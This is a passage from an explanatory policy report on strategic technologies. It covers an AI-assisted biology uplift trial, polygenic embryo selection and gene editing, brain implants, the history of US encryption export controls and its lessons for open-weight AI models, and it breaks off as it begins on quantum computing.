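The AI group did no better on the main measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. There were far fewer successes than the researchers had planned for, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks.

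The models were least helpful where beginners had trouble noticing mistakes. They often suggested wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA, and participants could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold an instrument.

The results suggest that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle in the summer of 2025. Aum Shinrikyo's failures and the size of the Soviet workforce suggest the same. But the trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who would notice more of the errors and ask better questions, and the models it used are now well over a year old. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. Participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

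AI companies' safety thresholds also cover biology. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Participants in the trial used Claude Opus 4 and other models without safety filters, and most still failed. The companies had to decide what risk to accept before anyone had good laboratory evidence, so this result does not show that they were wrong.

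The thresholds determine when a company adds filters, watches accounts more closely and protects its model weights from theft. They do not bind other developers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. If a customer needs to order DNA and the supplier screens orders, the supplier's checks apply whichever model the customer has used.

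## Human enhancement: embryo selection, gene editing and brain implants

The contest over biotechnology is mostly about drugs, instruments and data, but a state might gain more by improving its own people. A country whose scientists, officers and engineers were much more capable than its rivals' would have an advantage in nearly every field, and governments want AI for the same reason. The proposed methods are choosing among embryos, editing their genes and connecting adult brains to computers. So far, companies sell only embryo selection as an enhancement.

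### What an embryo test measures

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo at a time to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Tests for single-gene diseases work well because the gene and the disease are so closely linked. Sickle cell anaemia, for example, results from a specific mutation in one gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

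Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate the effect of each variant by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. They then add up the effects of the variants a new person carries to get a polygenic score. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four American companies that sell polygenic tests of embryos: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Herasight and Nucleus offer predictions of intelligence.

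If parents pick the embryo with the highest score, a short formula gives the expected gain over the average of their embryos:

expected gain = i(n) × r × σ/√2

Here σ is the spread of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. The score's accuracy, r, is its correlation with the trait, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. i(n) is the expected highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The √2 appears because embryos of the same couple have half as much genetic variance as unrelated people, and spread is the square root of variance.

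With ten embryos and a score accuracy of 0.4, the gain is 1.54 × 0.4 × 15/√2, or about 6.5 IQ points. Using a hundred embryos would raise the gain by only about 60%, whereas doubling the score's accuracy would double it.

### Why scores do worse within families

A score that predicts well among strangers may be much worse at telling siblings apart. Parents provide both genes and a home, so a child with a high score tends to grow up with educated parents and plenty of books. Part of the score's success comes from predicting that home. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that siblings have the same parents and ancestry, so none of this helps to choose between embryos. The √2 does not correct for this problem, so companies have to measure r by comparing siblings.

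Scores also lose accuracy in populations unlike the one that supplied the data. Herasight built its score largely on UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 British volunteers. Among American children, the score's effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about 40% smaller in East Asian Americans than in European Americans, though the East Asian group had only 136 children. China therefore could not simply copy a British score and would need genetic data and test results from a very large number of its own people.

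### From 11.5 points to 3 and back to 7

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points if a test could read all the genetic differences between them, but no such test existed. They called the likely effects of selection alone over 50 years significant but not drastic, according to the abstract in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had worked.

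In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen calculated a lower ceiling of 9 points, because the common genetic variants that standard tests measure explain only about a third of the differences in intelligence scores. After accounting for embryos lost during IVF, he found that selection using the genetic scores available in 2016 would have added less than 1 point.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, then tested the idea on data from real people. They combined the genomes of 919 young Greek men in random pairs to simulate the embryos each pair might produce, and scored each embryo. The best of ten scored about 3 IQ points above average, and the best of five about 2.5.

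The same team also studied what would have happened if the parents in 28 large families, whose children had since grown up, had chosen by a score for height. That score was much more accurate than the one for IQ. Even so, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

Scores have improved since. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found an accuracy of 0.36, which the company adjusts to 0.46 to correct for a short, unreliable intelligence test. This correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than marks on one test. But the company keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the score.

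In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points. He used a large study of siblings to estimate how accurate any score built from common variants could become. He did not correct for unreliable tests, and a correction like Herasight's would raise his ceiling to nearly 8 points.

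| Estimate for ten embryos | Accuracy assumed or measured | Gain over the average embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | A test that reads all genetic differences | 11.5 points |
| Branwen, ceiling for common variants | About 0.57 | 9 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | About 0.21 | 3 points |
| Gusev, ceiling for common variants | About 0.37 | 6 points |
| Herasight's sibling test, in the formula | 0.36, or 0.46 after correction | 6 to 7 points |

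Company advertising tends to use larger numbers. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest, choosing the highest gains about half that, or 7 points, over the average embryo. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) discusses Herasight's claim of up to 9 points. With an accuracy of 0.45, the formula gives 9 points only with about twenty embryos, but a typical IVF cycle produces five usable ones.

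In practice, parents would usually gain less. By the age of 40, about 60% of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. The chosen embryo may also fail to implant, which leaves the parents with their second choice. Most parents care about health too, and Karavani and colleagues show that giving several unrelated traits equal weight divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. With five embryos, an accuracy of 0.4 and four such traits, the expected IQ gain falls from 4.9 points to about 2.5. Gusev notes that a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

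The estimate of "perhaps a few IQ points" in *Want a tall, smart child?*, by University of Melbourne researchers, therefore seems about right. Selection may also have side effects. Karavani and colleagues warn that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia. Among the American children, higher Herasight scores were not associated with more autistic traits, but nobody has followed children born from selected embryos into adulthood.

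### The delay of a generation

A child whose parents choose an embryo this month will be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, which is about when any benefit to the country's laboratories or armed forces would start. AI companies, by contrast, release better models every few months and use them immediately.

The effect on a whole country would also be small at current rates of use. IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births. If each of those children gained 6.5 IQ points, the average IQ of all American children born that year would rise by less than 0.2 points.

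Small gains matter more at the extremes. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has talked of giving parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT", according to Martschenko and Trejo. Similarly, a gain of 6.5 IQ points would roughly triple a child's chance of scoring above 145. If exceptional scientists produce most breakthroughs, the greater chance of very high scores is the best reason to expect a strategic effect. But even if all American IVF families selected for IQ, the number of American children scoring above 145 would rise by only about 5%.

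A government could increase the effect by making embryo selection routine, but it would have to persuade or force millions of women to take hormones and undergo egg collection, most of whom could conceive without either. The children might also emigrate. A country that wants more brilliant scientists can recruit trained ones from abroad in months.

Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those and select again, so that several generations pass in the laboratory before anyone is born. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on iterated embryo selection, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have done this in mice, but nobody has done it in humans. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using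 the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Each round of selection would also add to any errors in the score, and the child would still take two decades to grow up.

### Why editing is harder for intelligence than for disease

Unlike embryo selection, gene editing changes DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a particular stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a custom-made editor to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare liver disease. Any children he has will not inherit that change. An edit to an early embryo, however, can reach every cell, including the eggs or sperm, and pass to later generations.

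Gene editing is best suited to diseases with a single genetic cause. Traits like intelligence are harder to edit for several reasons, the first being that many genetic variants affect them. Suppose each edit adds 0.1 IQ points and has a 1% chance of causing serious damage. Gaining 10 points would then take 100 edits, and the chance of making them all without serious damage would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

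Another difficulty with gene editing is that polygenic scores are mostly built from markers. A marker may have no effect itself but usually sits near a variant that affects the trait. Markers are good enough for choosing an embryo, because the embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, including the variant. But an edit has to change the variant itself, and researchers mostly don't know which one it is. Many variants also affect several traits, so a change that improves one may harm another.

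Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*. His company sells embryo selection, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but the technical difficulties support his estimate.

### He Jiankui and the laws that followed

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the father was infected. The girls did not need this protection, since clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm. His own data suggested that the editing had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people, and that some cells may not have been edited. A third edited child was born in 2019.

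Chinese guidelines had banned such pregnancies since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two of his colleagues and found that all three had forged ethics documents. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

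China punished the scientist even though he had put it ahead of every other country. It probably did so because his experiment caused embarrassment and produced nothing of military or economic value.

The United States has no such criminal law. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve clinical trials before they begin. The rider bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. Any such application is treated as not received, so no trial can legally begin. The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research, and it would lapse if Congress left it out of a single annual budget.

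Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and that none explicitly allowed them. In 2019 eighteen scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on such pregnancies. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar meeting. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members have a strong interest in one, because another scandal could damage public trust in treatments for existing patients.

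Investors began to fund embryo editing anyway. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, also aims to prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio has said it hopes to offer enhancement eventually, and has considered working in Honduras. The American rider may therefore push the first trials abroad, although a company that waits for good safety evidence won't be ready for a trial in any country for years.

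### Why rules on selection leak

Rules on embryo selection vary more between countries than rules on gene editing do. Karavani and colleagues report that much of Europe allows embryo testing only for serious medical risks and that China does not permit selection for traits. The United States leaves the choice to clinics and parents. Professional societies have warned that polygenic tests are not ready for clinical use, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, but their advice does not bind the companies.

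Britain allows genetic tests on embryos only for conditions on an official list, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that patients had found a way round this. They used their right to their own data to obtain their embryos' genetic results, then sent the files to Herasight in the United States for ranking. Regulators can inspect clinics much more easily than they can stop patients from sending data abroad. British clinics are not supposed to choose an embryo based on these rankings, but it is hard to stop parents from stating a preference.

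### What brain implants can do

Brain-computer interfaces work in adults, so no one has to wait for children to grow up. Electrodes record the activity of nerve cells, and software learns which patterns go with an intended movement or word. In *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, Moran (2026) describes paralysed people who use implants to move a cursor, control a robotic arm or produce speech, some of them at home.

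By the end of 2023, only 67 people had taken part in trials of implants of this kind. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has since worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it announced that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, normally the stage before a company asks to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the company did not say how many people would take part in the trial.

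These implants restore lost abilities, and healthy people would gain very little from them. Moran writes of speech approaching the speed of conversation, which is about 150 words a minute, but two American teams reported decoding only 62 and 78 in 2023. Those rates are still a great improvement for someone who cannot speak. Neuralink's first participant controlled a cursor almost as well as the company's engineers did with a mouse, which requires no surgery.

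Reading brain signals also does not make anyone think better. The closest result to enhancement came from a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded in the 2010s. Researchers recorded brain activity in a small group of epilepsy patients during successful recall, then stimulated each patient's memory centres in the same patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. They already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, and epilepsy often damages memory, so the result may not apply to healthy people.

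### Soldiers

Armed forces have long used drugs to enhance soldiers in modest ways. Several gave their troops amphetamines in the Second World War, and the US Air Force later approved other stimulants for long flights. Research since then has been more ambitious. In 2019 DARPA funded six teams to develop non-surgical brain interfaces that able-bodied troops could use to control drones or defend computer networks. *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a US Army study from the same year, forecast direct links between brains and machines by the middle of the century.

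The British and German defence ministries published *Human Augmentation* in 2021. It described the person as a military "platform", like a ship or aircraft, and argued that whoever best combined people and machines would win. Neither ministry said it would soon give its soldiers implants.

Chinese military writers have also shown interest in human enhancement. Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick documented in 2019 that some described biology as a new domain of war. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had tested biological enhancement on its soldiers. He published no evidence, and China denied the claim. A year later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry", which it never explained.

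Public evidence shows that the United States, Britain, Germany and China are interested in enhancing soldiers, but not that any of them has an enhanced force. An implant would also be an odd choice for an army when a headset, a keyboard or a better autopilot can do most of the same things. Soldiers cannot easily refuse orders, so their consent to surgery would be doubtful. After leaving the military, they would still need someone to maintain the device for the rest of their lives.

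### Controls on neurotechnology

In 2018 the Commerce Department listed brain-computer interfaces among the technologies it might put under export controls. In October 2021 it asked companies and researchers whether the technology could give the United States or its rivals a military or intelligence advantage, and how controls would affect American research. It held a public conference in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had issued no rule specific to the technology.

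There was good reason to hesitate over a licence requirement. Chinese teams have implanted their own devices, so the United States does not have a monopoly to protect. In 2025, seven Chinese government bodies set a goal of major technical breakthroughs by 2027. Many of the components are ordinary medical electronics. Requiring licences would also have delayed trials for paralysed patients while the military use was still hypothetical.

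UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has focused on protecting users. In November 2025 its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and brain data, require informed consent, and discourage non-medical use in children. It also warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor workers. The recommendation is not binding, no inspectors check compliance, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

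### Enhancement as a safer route than AI

Some people who fear advanced AI would prefer to make humans smarter instead. An enhanced person would still have familiar human motives and a single body, and could not be copied. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for gains well above the 3 to 7 IQ points that it attributes to embryo tests by one company, Heliospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has proposed an international halt to AI development during which people would try to make themselves smarter.

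In 2013, MIRI was unsure whether human enhancement would reduce the risks from AI. It thought iterated embryo selection might be one of very few technologies able to raise human intelligence enough to matter for AI. A wiser population might handle AI better. But MIRI suspected that the work of making AI powerful is easier to divide among many researchers than the work of making it safe, so extra talent might speed up the first more than the second.

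Timing is a greater problem for this plan now than it was then. The first children of a new programme would start work in the 2050s, and AI is already speeding up AI research. Enhancement through embryos could replace AI only if governments first agreed to stop AI development for decades. The plan depends far more on such an agreement than on better genetics, and states that reached one would already have dealt with the most urgent danger.

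### Objections on grounds of equality and disability

The simplest objection is safety, since a child cannot consent to an experiment that lasts a lifetime. Another is inequality. Martschenko and Trejo compare the companies' promises with the film *Gattaca*, in which society divides into genetic haves and have-nots. D'Agostino observes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. An IVF cycle alone often costs an American couple more than $15,000. The advantage is a few IQ points, probably less than a good school provides, but wealthy parents can buy both, and their children could add to the genetic gain in the next generation.

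Fechtel worries about pressure on parents, who may feel they have failed a child if they decline the test. Disability advocates object that choosing against a condition implies that people who live with it should not have been born, and may weaken public support for them. Defenders answer that a couple can prefer a healthy child without thinking less of anyone. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that parents who can choose ought to select the child with the best prospects.

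Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* associates trait selection with eugenics, the movement that led governments to sterilise people by force in the early twentieth century. Private choice differs from that history because no official decides who may have children, but the difference would shrink if a state adopted selection for strategic reasons. Voluntary use by a few per cent of families hardly changes a country, so a government seeking an advantage over its rivals would have to pressure the rest to take part.

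### The case that the strategic effect is small

Even sceptics who accept a gain of 7 points can point out that it arrives after 25 years, belongs to individuals who may move abroad, and is available to any rival with IVF clinics and enough data. The data are the scarcest input, but research databases share them widely because medicine needs them too.

A reliable way to make human eggs from stem cells would weaken this argument, since it would remove the limit on the number of embryos and make repeated selection possible. Other governments would still have time to respond, because the first children selected this way would take about twenty years to reach university. Researchers would also probably publish such a breakthrough, since infertile couples are the obvious customers.

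## Encryption export controls from the 1970s to 2000

Knowledge and software are harder to keep inside a country than machines. The United States tried to contain both knowledge and software for encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, nearly all buyers of good encryption were governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had hardly any competition at home.

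### Public-key encryption and the warning letter

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. They also proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a practical system, RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product.

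According to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although the two men had seen no secret material. British government mathematicians had found much the same methods a few years earlier, but keeping them secret did not prevent the Americans from discovering them independently.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on encryption, to warn that publishing papers on the subject might break the arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Hellman did so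 in October, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government also used patent law. When George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

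The NSA also read applications to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. It had missed the threat in an early proposal from Rivest because the wording was so general. In 1980 it objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his results would be classified. The foundation eventually paid for both projects.

Inman drafted a law to restrict publication, but it had no chance in Congress. He settled for voluntary review, in which authors sent papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time and could ignore the agency's objections. By 1982 the agency had read about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein points out that the field then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The arrangement lasted about a decade and, in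 Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied.

### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology through universities as well as through spies and front companies. Inman suggested that other sciences might adopt the kind of review that cryptographers had accepted. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem.

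Corson's panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal from Western technology, but that very little of that gain came from open university research. It recommended leaving most research free and classifying the few results that needed secrecy. It also allowed for a narrow grey area of unclassified but restricted work. Research fell in this area only if it was in a fast-moving field with direct military uses, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and was unavailable from other countries with weaker controls.

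President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If the government needed to control such research, it was to do so by classifying it. The directive applied to federally funded work and left restrictions in existing laws in place. American export rules similarly exempt fundamental research, and that exemption covered Kawaoka's bird flu paper in 2012.

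Cryptographers could therefore publish how a system worked, but a company still needed permission to sell a product that used it abroad.

### The munitions list, CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States had two systems of export control. The Commerce Department handled dual-use goods and considered whether foreign competitors sold the same thing. The State Department handled munitions, which needed a licence for each named customer. It could refuse a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that the government put all encryption on the munitions list, whatever its purpose. Software companies often sold through resellers without knowing who the final customer was, so they could hardly use this system.

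The Western allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949. Any member could block a proposed sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Some companies evaded these restrictions. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers, and lied about what they were selling.

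CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members agree on common lists, and any member can block a change to them. Each government decides on its own exports and cannot veto another's. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have increasingly agreed on new controls outside the Arrangement.

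American export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, without the government having to ask Congress to restrict its use there. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and selling a stronger version at home cost extra money and showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weaker export version everywhere or left encryption out.

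### Why 40 bits was weak

In 1992 the government agreed to quick approval for products that used either of two algorithms from RSA Data Security, with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so the number of possible keys is:

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could try all of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit keys in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, the official American system since 1977, would have taken 65,536 times as long. The NSA had wanted that standard to use only 48-bit keys.

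In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in under three days, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities.

| Key length | Possible keys | All keys on a 1992 personal computer | All keys on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month | 12 seconds |
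| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5,500 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Even 40-bit encryption would have been a nuisance to the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record and cannot try a trillion keys on each one in that time.

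### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys much longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him but dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, so foreigners could legally buy the printed code even though sending it abroad on a disk was illegal.

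In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach by proposing the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a strong 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authorisation could combine the halves to listen. The proposal drew 320 comments, almost all hostile, including some from other federal agencies. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get the encryption without giving the police usable access. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000, according to Landau's history, *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

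Foreign buyers had an obvious reason to refuse a telephone if the US government held its encryption keys. Gilmore (2025) adds in *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow* that the NSA never had a good answer for why every other government would not demand the same access.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program online. He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. A district court agreed, as did two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

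By then many other countries also supplied encryption products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Open-source software made the rules even harder to apply, because American developers could export an operating system without encryption and foreign programmers could then add it.

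Official opinion was also shifting. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study commissioned by Congress, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Opponents of the controls had expected the study's panel, which included many former officials, to back the administration. The government moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department that year and raised the general limit to 56 bits in 1998, though customers already wanted 128. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives.

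The White House gave way in September 1999, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and programmers could post open-source code after notifying the government. Exporters still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments and for much of the equipment for national telephone networks, which were the NSA's main targets. The agency preferred a rule it could help write to a law from Congress, and according to Landau it used its consent to argue for more money to break into computer networks.

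Historians have not established how much each of these pressures mattered. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* notes that few studies weigh the explanations for the end of the key-holding policy. The book and the lawsuit made the rules look absurd and legally doubtful, but Congress and the computer industry were probably more important, since they could have ended the controls by law.

### Flaws that outlasted the rules

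Websites and browsers kept the old "export-grade" settings for years after 2000 to stay compatible with outdated software. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting traffic between a browser and a website made them use a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit. Finding the private key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates accepted such keys.

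Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a single week of calculation an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. The NSA had wanted weak encryption for foreigners, but these attacks worked on Americans too, and anyone with modest resources could use them.

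### Failure or delay

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed because knowledge spread through journals and open-source software. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls and worked for a computer company that had to obey them, still judge that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. Clint Brooks, the NSA official who developed the idea behind Clipper, wrote that the agency had worked for years to keep commercial encryption weak enough to break. Gilmore quotes Brooks's recollection of an NSA director saying they had managed to "put a finger in the dike" whenever a leak occurred.

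The controls may get too much credit for this delay. Inman told Stanford Magazine that encryption spread abroad much more slowly than he had feared because "there was no demand" outside governments. Internet shopping created demand in the mid-1990s, when the effect of the controls is easiest to see. Bernstein writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that 95% of secure web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA keys. The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years. Lack of demand accounts for much of the rest of the two decades that the NSA gained.

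Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999 under the old rules, despite industry warnings that weak encryption would hold back online commerce. The controls did more harm to security. Soviet diplomats had been intercepting American defence contractors' telephone calls since at least the early 1970s, and better commercial encryption would have made such spying harder. Inman has since changed his mind, saying after the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could get strong encryption to companies.

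### What carries over to downloadable AI models

Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight AI models, since anyone can copy the files at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares model weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges, and argues for controlling the hardware instead. The Biden administration's abandoned 2025 rule followed the encryption precedent in exempting published weights.

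AI restrictions, like encryption export controls, have also affected domestic users. Export rules weakened Americans' own software in the 1990s, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off Americans too.

Hardware is the biggest difference between encryption and AI. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any personal computer, so there was no chokepoint left once the code was out. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion numerical parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 Nvidia H100 chips can hold. But this obstacle shrinks with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months, which cuts it to an eighth in two years.

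Far fewer organisations can make a leading AI model than could write an encryption program from a published paper. A government could therefore stop its own companies from releasing model weights, but it could not recall weights already published or stop foreign companies from releasing theirs. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that keeping weights private helps much, because attackers can extract training data and parameters from a closed model by querying it. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but copying part of a model's abilities this way still takes more work than downloading the whole model.

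The case for releasing encryption also does not transfer easily to AI. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made American companies safer even though it made the NSA's work harder. An AI model can help attackers as well as defenders search for software flaws. Bernstein's free speech argument may also be weaker for AI, since programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's trillions of numbers.

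## Quantum computing and the breaking of public-key encryption

RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, another public-key method that uses shorter keys, remained in use after the export disputes of the 1990s and now protect most internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break both. A government that had one could read other governments' messages, including old ones it had stored, which is the main reason governments treat quantum computing as a strategic technology.

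A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which may be single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a combination of the two, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all its possible values. But measuring the group gives only one of those values, so the machine can't break encryption by trying every key at once. It is much faster than an ordinary computer only on problems where the wrong answers can be made to cancel out, as waves do. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that factoring large numbers is such a problem.

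### Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm

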